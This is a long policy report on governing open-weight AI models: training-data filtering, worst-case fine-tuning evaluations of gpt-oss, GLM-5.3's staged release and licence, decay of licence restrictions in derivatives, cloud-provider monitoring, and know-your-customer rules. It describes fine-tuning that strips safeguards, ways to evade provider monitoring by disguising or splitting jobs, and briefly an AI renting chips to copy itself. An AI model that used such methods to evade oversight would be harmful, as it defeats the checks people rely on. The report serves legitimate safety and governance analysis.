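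The researchers measured the effect with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and filtering did not measurably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

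The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Harmless fine-tuning on general text did not bring the knowledge back. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful content. Filtering therefore has an advantage for derivatives, because a start-up can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to.

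The attacks were small, though. Each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and a determined group could afford far more.

The filter fails when someone supplies the missing information along with the question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

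Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training its open-weight gpt-oss models, but they still did as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut.

It is also unclear how well the method works outside biology. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that recently published the models Inkling and Inkling-Small, suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge depends on specific experimental findings in particular documents. If so, a developer could remove that knowledge without harming ordinary use, but this would not work if a capable model could work out the missing findings. Hacking knowledge looks harder to filter out because hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

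### Testing the model an attacker could make

OpenAI has already run the kind of test that Tse and colleagues recommend, on a version altered as an attacker might alter it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and further versions with extra training in biology or hacking.

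OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High", the danger level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that had already been released. It never beat o3 on hacking tests, and neither model could break into a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that even the altered versions fell short of High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights.

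Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better by using more varied training data and more elaborate tools, or by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

Much of the case for release rests on that comparison. The argument is that one more model adds little risk if equally dangerous ones are already public. Repeated often enough, this argument could justify almost any level of danger. If each new open model scored three points above the last, ten releases would raise the level by 30 points, though no single increase would look large. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well.

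Thinking Machines used a similar comparison for Inkling. It had four outside organisations test the model, and it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. But the company does not describe any extra training in biology or hacking, so it tested a milder worst case than OpenAI did. The difference may be small in biology, since most of OpenAI's gains came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. For hacking, a Chinese model released in August 2026 shows how much further training can increase a model's abilities.

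### GLM-5.3, a release in stages

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights. It had built the model by giving GLM-5.2, which was already public, more training after the main run. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The card reports these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
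|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, longer time limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of the time at finding software flaws but was well behind them at turning those flaws into attacks. Its gain over GLM-5.2 is still striking because the two share a base model. Developers could not have filtered the original training data to target an ability that appeared so late, and testing GLM-5.2 with only its refusals removed would have missed it.

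Z.AI planned to give access first to selected partners, then to users of its own service, and to publish the weights last. Little evidence of the partner stage is public. A demonstration page, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces a sign-up form that invites organisations in AI, security and research to explore working with the model. The page does not name any partners or show that any got access before paying customers. SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers to Z.AI's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 while the weights were still private.

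Z.ai said it needed two weeks for safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The weights then appeared on Hugging Face, on 25 August according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, or on 28 August according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone could download them without approval. Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads on 2 September, and the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, later showed more than 440,000. Cornelißen says the model needs at least 217 GB of memory to run, far more than a home graphics card holds. Many people who downloaded it must therefore have used servers or rented chips.

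Delaying a release to harden the model offers limited protection once the weights are public. A delay is more useful if defenders spend it using the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, but two weeks is little time for that, especially for organisations that patch slowly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking.

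Thinking Machines proposes a slower version of staged release. A developer would begin with monitored access for a limited group, then open its service to the public, and could let customers fine-tune the model on its servers before publishing the weights. At each of these stages, the developer could still watch for misuse and withdraw access. The company says the stages need not end in publication and that each step should depend on evidence from the previous one. Z.AI, by contrast, announced its deadline in advance. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so its proposal suits its business, and it has not yet published the conditions under which it would stop.

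### What the GLM-5.3 licence requires

GLM-5.2 came under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people do almost anything with the software. GLM-5.3 has its own licence. noze found that it follows the MIT text almost word for word, apart from one added condition. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, reproduces that clause. It applies to a company that meets two tests:

- The company or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business.
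- The whole group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

Such a company must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model, or any derivative, for a commercial purpose. Z.AI decides what the review covers, but the review must be reasonable. Model as a Service means giving outsiders access to inference or fine-tuning with real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. According to noze, this excludes both finished products with the model built into particular features and services that only pass requests on to a model someone else hosts.

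The clause can be defended on safety grounds. Amazon, Microsoft or Google could offer GLM-5.3 to a huge number of customers within days, and a review would let Z.AI ask how they screen those customers and what they do about attacks. Z.AI also introduced the clause with the first GLM model whose hacking ability had worried the company.

The commercial explanation fits the details better. The danger of a hosted model depends on who uses it and how closely the host monitors them, and revenue measures neither. A small host that doesn't check its customers needs no review, while the biggest cloud companies need one even though they already have large security teams. Those companies are also the best placed to undercut Z.AI's own paid service. Read literally, the clause even covers a cloud company's internal commercial use of the model, which involves no outside customers. Terms based on revenue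 are also common in the industry. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires a separate agreement from companies above a certain revenue.

The safety case for the clause would be stronger if Z.AI published the standard it applies and rejected companies that failed it. A cloud company that dislikes the review can decline to host GLM-5.3, which would leave the model to smaller platforms that nobody has reviewed. The licence also has no list of forbidden uses, so a criminal who downloads the weights to attack a hospital does not violate it.

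### How restrictions disappear in derivatives

Other developers do forbid particular uses. The licences of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models restrict defamation and harassment, for example, and Gemma's requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Such terms work only if whoever receives the model next can see them.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked how often that happens. In October 2025 they collected the public information on 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face, and they reconstructed about a million links between models and their derivatives. They then used a program to search the licence texts for ethical restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or malware. In a test on 200 licences that people had also checked, 96% of the licences the program flagged did contain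 restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them.

They followed 1,916 restricted models through 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away. Visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, so the share of descendants that still show them after *h* steps is roughly

share = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. The curve is a fit to the data, and individual model families vary around it.

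Xu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of models whose status an outsider could determine from public information about the model and its ancestors. It fell to 38% after one step, was around half over the next few, and dropped to 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share falls below 20% there. The name makes the situation sound better than it is, because an outsider already cannot tell which terms apply to most models just one step from the original.

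The restrictions disappear when someone fine-tunes a model and does not restate its terms, although the model's abilities carry over automatically. Many people include no licence at all. Of 1.7 million repositories that *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined, only almost 650,000 had one. Other people choose a different licence, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences drift from commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones as people build on each other's models.

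For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at Python software packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Starting from packages with a strict licence, they found that average strictness fell by more than half over two steps and then roughly levelled off. This suggests that openness alone does not cause the collapse, although the strictness of a software licence is a different measure from the presence of an ethical restriction.

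They also simulated changes that Hugging Face could make. Copying a parent model's licence to derivatives that lack one did not move the horizon until the site enforced the rule on more than half of them, because many families of models have no known licence to copy. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, with wide variation between runs. But that simulation treats any model with no known terms as restricted by default, which would be wrong for some models.

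### Who can enforce a licence?

A missing licence does not cancel the original terms. Xu and colleagues stress that their results concern what outsiders can check, and that a restriction may remain legally binding even when it no longer appears anywhere on a model's page. The developer that granted the licence usually has to enforce it. A person harmed by a derivative is not a party to the agreement and would normally have to sue on other grounds.

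To enforce a licence term, the developer must first learn of the breach and find out who is responsible. That is realistic when a company sells a product under its own name, much harder when an anonymous account uploads an altered model, and close to hopeless when someone runs a model privately. Z.AI's clause is probably among the more enforceable terms in any open-weight licence, because it applies to a few well-known companies that have lawyers and a lot to lose. Even so, a derivative could reach a cloud company labelled as plain MIT, with nothing to show that it came from GLM-5.3.

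Download sites can act on a licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing. Staff treated the model as political use and cited a term in the licence of a project it was built on. The restriction worked because an earlier developer happened to include it and someone at the site looked for it. A site that relied on this method would protect people only against uses that an upstream developer had thought to forbid.

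*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes legal liability instead. Companies that distribute open-weight models commercially would bear a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm, similar to the EU's revised product liability rules. Victims could then bring claims themselves, whatever the licence said. The proposal would give companies a reason to check derivatives before selling access to them, but it would not cover people who share models for free.

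### The dispute over restricting open weights

All of these measures depend on developers' willingness to use them. In July 2026 the American government considered imposing sanctions. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had nearly matched the best American models, and a White House official accused Moonshot of *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers of open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

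Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would leave society with a few points of failure. They wanted any protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

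OpenAI's position was hard to follow. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported more scrutiny. It also reported that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks objected that new rules could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter within days. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

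Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban. He called open models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities, and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not stop criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

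The two sides therefore agree about bans but disagree about what to do before a release. The letter's signatories expect openness to help defenders, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. His best example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, but vaccines and other defences take years. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, though the owner must install the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw.

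Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with those. But Amodei has the better argument on timing, because released weights can't be withdrawn once someone demonstrates harm. His proposal still needs a standard for passing the test, and neither he nor Thinking Machines has said how much added risk would be too much.

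Testing before release also needs other countries to take part, since so many open models are Chinese. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that restricting access tends to push the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China and thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible. Z.AI has accepted testing before release, at least in principle, in the voluntary framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

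## Overseeing rented chips: what a cloud provider can see and stop

Many people who run the largest open-weight models rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider can still intervene after the developer has lost control of the weights, because it controls the building, the power and the network, and is technically able to shut off any customer. Its main weakness is that it usually doesn't know what the customer is doing.

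How much a cloud provider knows depends partly on what it rents out. With a virtual machine, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and divides the server into separate parts. With *bare metal*, the customer gets the whole server and is responsible for all the software on it, though the provider still runs the network.

### What the provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined what providers know about their customers' work. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies.

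| Information | What it shows | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Who is paying, and from where they connect | Yes, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Almost impossible |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and when | Yes, but it wastes computing time |
| Traffic between servers | Whether the servers are working on the same job | Yes, but it wastes computing time |
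| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | What type of job is running | Yes, usually with a loss of speed |
| Code, training data, weights, prompts and outputs | What the job is for | The provider doesn't normally look |

Providers already collect most of this to bill customers and keep the machines running. Only some record activity inside each chip, and when a customer rents a bare-metal server, the provider may have no software on it to measure that activity. The provider's machines store the customer's weights and process its prompts, but providers promise not to look at customer data unless they must do so to keep the system working or comply with the law.

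The start-up from the earlier example, which fine-tunes an open-weight model for a companion app, would rent eight H100s for three days. Its provider would see a paying customer and 576 chip-hours of heavy use. The records would look the same if the start-up were removing the model's safeguards.

### What a bill reveals

Bills say more about large jobs. Suppose a customer rents 1,024 H100s for 30 days, or 737,280 chip-hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, half its eight-bit speed, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that. The total is then

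1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.06×10²⁴ FLOP

This is about ten times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, a tenth of its threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. It is also about a third of the 3×10²⁴ FLOP used to train the model that the start-up used. A customer who spent the whole month fine-tuning that model would use roughly enough compute to count as a provider under EU law.

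The 40% is an assumption, because a bill records how long the chips were rented, not how much computation they did. If the chips sat idle for half the month, the true total would be half as large. A bill gives a more reliable upper limit. Even if every chip ran at its full eight-bit speed all month, the total would be about 5.3×10²⁴ FLOP, so the customer could not have trained a model above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on these chips alone that month.

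Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, but the formula above gives about 38,000. A provider that looked only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss some qualifying runs.

Inference could produce the same bill as training. The customer's 1.06×10²⁴ FLOP would train the start-up's base model on about 4.8 trillion tokens. Running the model takes a third as much compute per token, so the same compute could process about 14 trillion tokens, enough for more than a billion conversations of 10,000 tokens each. The real figure would probably be lower because inference tends to use chips less efficiently.

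### Telling training from inference

Network and power measurements can help a cloud provider tell training a model apart from serving it to users. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one job at a fairly constant rate. They exchange data with each other in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A service that answers users' requests receives traffic from outside, and its load rises and falls with demand.

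Heim and colleagues think providers could use these patterns to recognise very large training runs and large-scale inference. They cite a classifier, built on data from more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished between ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But distinguishing architectures is a different task from telling training from inference. Researchers in this field also mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and real customers' work varies more.

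An accuracy of 95% might also be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that it must report, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could state in advance what they plan to run. The provider would then check whether its measurements match the stated plan and follow up when they don't.

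The patterns also change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires the model to produce large numbers of outputs, so much of it looks like inference. Customers can disguise a job by using unusual number formats or leaving memory idle. This wastes computing time, which might deter a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a run but would hardly matter to someone fine-tuning a model on eight chips.

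Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of job the provider's chips were running. A model that answers customer-service questions and one that writes malware can produce the same power draw and network traffic.

### Splitting a job among providers

A customer can divide a job so that no provider sees all of it. The simplest way is to save the partly trained weights at one provider and continue training at another. Suppose a run needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the customer spends 45 days at each of two providers, each sees only 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track how fast a customer computes, as well as the total. Few customers need 38,000 chips at once, so either provider could ask questions even though neither half of the run reaches the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

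If the customer uses both providers at once, each also sees fewer chips. But the two sites then have to exchange data throughout the run, which slows training and creates traffic that the providers can measure.

Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split a training run across providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest current models, a developer would have to split a next-generation run across more than ten providers to stay below it, and few companies have that much capacity to rent. This argument works only for runs far above the threshold, because a developer whose run is 1.5 times the threshold needs only two providers.

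Inference is much easier to split, because each copy of a model can work independently. If a model fits on one eight-chip server, 1,024 chips can run 128 copies. The customer could spread them over ten providers with little loss of speed, and each provider would see only about 13 servers.

To detect a job split across several cloud providers, the providers would have to compare their records. Because they are competitors, antitrust law may limit what they can tell each other about customers. Heim and colleagues propose a system that would let providers share the necessary information without exposing the rest. Nearly every large provider would need to take part, since a customer could move part of the job to one that didn't.

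### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers of AI rules. Their proposal targets the few customers with enough compute to build or run frontier models. A provider's records support some of these roles much better than others.

| Role | What the provider would do | What it can do with the information it has |
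|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft or sabotage | Stop opportunistic attackers, but probably not a well-funded state |
| Record keeper | Keep data on customers and their use of chips | Do this now, since billing already requires most of it |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and what they have declared | Check identity, and the type and size of very large jobs, but not which model or data they use |
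| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Close an account, but not block a particular model |

Security matters least for open-weight models, because nobody needs to steal weights that are already public. Record keeping is more useful. If investigators trace an attack to a rented server, the provider's records may show who paid for the server, though they can't prevent the attack. This depends on the customer having given a real identity, so governments have considered legally requiring providers to check it.

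A provider can verify how much compute a customer uses more reliably than what the customer uses it for. *Confidential computing* might help with the latter. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected mode in which a customer can run code without exposing it to the provider. The chip can then produce a signed statement about what ran, which a customer could use, for example, to prove that it had carried out a particular safety test without showing anyone the model. The technique was still unproven in commercial use in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues. It can also hide a job from the provider, so it would help oversight only if a law or contract required customers to share the signed statements.

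If a government ordered cloud companies to stop running a dangerous open-weight model, a provider could close the accounts of customers it knew were using the model. But to find the others, it would have to inspect customers' files or rely on what customers told it.

All four roles also depend on the provider being independent of its customer. Google and Meta supply chips to their own AI teams, and nobody outside either company checks those teams' records. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections and direct inspections by a regulator in such cases. Meta's recommendation systems also lack this outside check.

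### What acceptable use policies forbid

Without a specific law, a provider's power over its customers comes from its contracts. The acceptable use policy of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is less than a page long (AWS, 2021). CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) is much more detailed, and Google's level of detail is between the two.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last updated | July 2021 | After February 2026 | September 2021 |
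| Main bans | Crime, fraud, serious harm, child abuse, hacking, spam | Much the same, plus non-consensual explicit images and attempts to evade filters | Much the same, plus content that endangers public health or safety, and unapproved cryptocurrency mining |
| AI clause | None | Applies the policy to AI agents | None |
| Monitoring | AWS may investigate suspected violations | The policy reserves no specific right | CoreWeave may investigate but has no duty to |
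| What triggers a cut-off | Content or resources that violate the policy | Failure to comply, subject to the customer's contract | A violation in CoreWeave's good-faith judgement, even an accidental one |
| Resellers and other users | Customers may not let others break the rules | The policy binds resellers, who may not let their users break it | Customers are responsible for their end users |

AWS and CoreWeave wrote their policies before ChatGPT came out. Google's is newer and replaced a version that Google (2026) issued in February. But their bans on fraud or hacking apply whether or not the customer uses AI, so a criminal who rents chips to attack a hospital breaks all three policies, whatever the model's licence allows.

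The policies are less clear about work that makes a model more dangerous before anyone has used it to cause harm. Someone who removes an open-weight model's safeguards and publishes the result may not have broken any law. AWS could argue that this facilitates serious harm, and CoreWeave could argue that it endangers public safety, but neither policy mentions it. CoreWeave requires written permission to mine cryptocurrency but has no similar rule for training a model to find biological weapons.

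Microsoft (2025) says the standard terms for Azure, its cloud service, prohibit customers from storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The AWS, Google and CoreWeave policies don't mention mass surveillance by name. Fluidstack, a smaller AI cloud, bars customers from using its services unlawfully or letting others do so (*Acceptable Use*, 2025).

Rules for resellers matter because the provider may not know who the final user is. AWS's terms for US federal agencies that buy through another company (2020) make their access conditional on following the AWS policy. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) treat an authorised reseller as the customer. Such terms let the provider hold someone responsible but don't identify who is using the chips.

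### What large customers negotiate

CoreWeave's standard terms let it suspend a customer at its own discretion and read customer information to investigate a violation. Its biggest customers have negotiated away most of this authority.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers. OpenAI must follow the acceptable use policy, but CoreWeave can't end the contract if OpenAI breaks it. CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the cost of any resulting third-party claims. It can suspend the service for a few reasons, such as a court order, a binding demand from a regulator, agreed maintenance or unpaid bills. It can't look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and it can't collect usage statistics detailed enough to reveal that data.

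CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is less restrictive. Breaching the acceptable use policy breaches the contract, but the suspension clause covers only emergency maintenance, security and government demands. CoreWeave may use Meta's data only to provide the service or as the law requires.

These terms make commercial sense. A company that trains a model on tens of thousands of chips can't risk a supplier stopping the run over a disputed reading of a policy, and OpenAI has its own safety framework. But the terms leave CoreWeave with little independent power over the customers that use the most compute. It can cut off a small customer on standard terms much more easily, though that customer's work is also harder to notice.

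Both contracts let CoreWeave act on government orders. A law letting a regulator order a suspension could therefore cover customers that CoreWeave's own policy cannot.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The best-documented case of a cloud company enforcing its terms against a powerful customer involves Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that the unit had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. They also reported that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data (summarised in Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*).

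Microsoft had already reviewed its work with the Israeli military and said in May that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. On 25 September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers used the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files (Smith, 2025). Microsoft's records included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith also credited the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

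The case shows that a provider can act without reading customer data, but that it may depend heavily on outsiders to learn of misuse. Microsoft had been supplying the storage for about three years, but a large storage bill could be for video, backups or scientific data. The company opened its second review only after journalists reported what the files contained. Providers can't count on similar help with rented chips, because most misuse won't attract an investigation by a major newspaper.

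Microsoft also withdrew late, 50 days after the article appeared. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to AWS. That account comes from the Guardian, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not damaged their operations. They had reason to play down the effect, but if they were right, the surveillance continued after Microsoft withdrew.

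פיאלקוב (2026) reported in *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל* that Microsoft changed its procedures in June 2026, after the external review ended. The company promised stricter human rights checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to אדלסון (2026) in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*. Those channels could help with the problem the case exposed, because an engineer who works with a customer may know more about a project than the billing system records.

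### Privacy, confidentiality and power

Customers keep medical records, trade secrets and private messages on rented servers, and many would object if closer oversight meant that the cloud provider searched them. Heim and colleagues agree that providers should not have general access to customers' code and data. They would have providers oversee only the few companies that use frontier-scale compute, and rely on billing and technical measurements to do so. Data protection law mainly covers individuals, so it restricts information about companies less.

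That reply is convincing for very large training runs but less so for smaller jobs. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed measurements can reveal something about a customer's data. Extending the scheme to catch harmful fine-tunes would mean watching thousands of ordinary customers, and the measurements would still not show which fine-tunes were harmful.

Commercial confidentiality is a separate concern, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as rent out chips. They could use records of a rival's chip use to tell when it is training a new model and how large the model is. Governments might want the same information for strategic reasons. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the authorities only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would limit what governments receive, but providers would still hold the records.

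Oversight could also give the biggest cloud companies an advantage, because they can more easily afford compliance staff and monitoring systems. Heim and colleagues would limit the burden by exempting smaller customers and helping providers with shared standards and open-source tools. But exempting smaller customers leaves out much of the activity that the leading labs' policies don't cover. If the rules applied only to the largest providers, customers could move to smaller ones.

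Berger is more concerned with who decides. A private company cut off part of a state's intelligence system, and no court or legislature took part. He sees some value in this, because courts often defer to governments on national security and a supplier may be one of the few remaining checks. But a supplier could also shut down a lawful programme, and security agencies may respond by avoiding private clouds altogether. He wants companies to publish clear rules about which uses they will refuse, and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say.

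Published rules would help customers predict a provider's decisions but would not give them a way to appeal. Heim and colleagues propose that the government set the conditions for losing access to compute and provide a process for appeals and corrections. This would be fairer than leaving each company to decide alone, but it would not protect people when the government is the customer, as in the Israeli case. In such cases, the provider's freedom to refuse may still matter.

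## Identifying the customer who rents compute

A cloud provider's records help an investigator only if they lead to a real person or company. Banks have faced the same problem for decades, and proposals for checking the customers who rent AI chips borrow heavily from their methods.

### How banks check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its scheme on American banking rules. A bank must verify each customer's identity and, if the customer is a company, identify its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then assesses each customer's risk, examines riskier customers more closely, monitors accounts and reports suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office.

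Bank reporting requirements did little until the government enforced them. From 1972 to 1985 regulators let banks ignore them, and most did. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums between days or accounts. Congress made this practice, called *structuring*, a crime.

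Criminals also hide behind shell companies. From January 2024, a federal rule required companies registered in the United States to tell FinCEN who controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, so the register is now little help with American shells. The checks are expensive too. Financial crime compliance in the United States cost $40.7 billion in 2022, by one estimate that Egan and Heim cite.

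### Egan and Heim's proposal for compute

Egan and Heim would require cloud providers to run similar checks on customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. They would set this threshold as a total number of operations, and in 2023 they suggested starting at the number used for models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

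A provider would begin the checks before a customer reached the threshold. It would collect:

- proof of incorporation, the registered address and the names of directors and board members
- the full names, nationalities and home addresses of key staff and beneficial owners
- a short description of what the compute is for
- details of anyone to whom the customer sublets the chips.

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would verify customers' identities against government registers and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who had said it would only run a finished model. It would report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. Most of the suggested warning signs concern sanctions lists and links to countries of concern, but another is a request for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced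 models, which could alert a government to an unknown company attempting a very large training run. The provider would also confirm that every customer covered by these checks is a legal entity, so that an AI system acting on its own could not rent chips to copy itself.

The scheme would deliberately leave many AI customers without in-depth checks. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some much smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they think checking every AI customer in depth would burden the industry and overwhelm the government with information. Their proposal also focuses on training and leaves most questions about inference open.

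They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to cloud computing because a provider can cut off access to rented chips, whereas a government cannot take back exported ones. They would have barred only companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology.

### The American rules before November 2026

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers did the same.

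Commerce had not finalized the proposed rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The revocation removed the mandate for requiring reports of training runs. It did not affect the separate January 2021 order that underlies the identity checks, but those checks are not binding until Commerce finalizes the rule.

The US government relied on export controls, which covered sales of chips but not rentals. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is elsewhere. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, repeated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance did not force genuine data-centre operators to stop using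 chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

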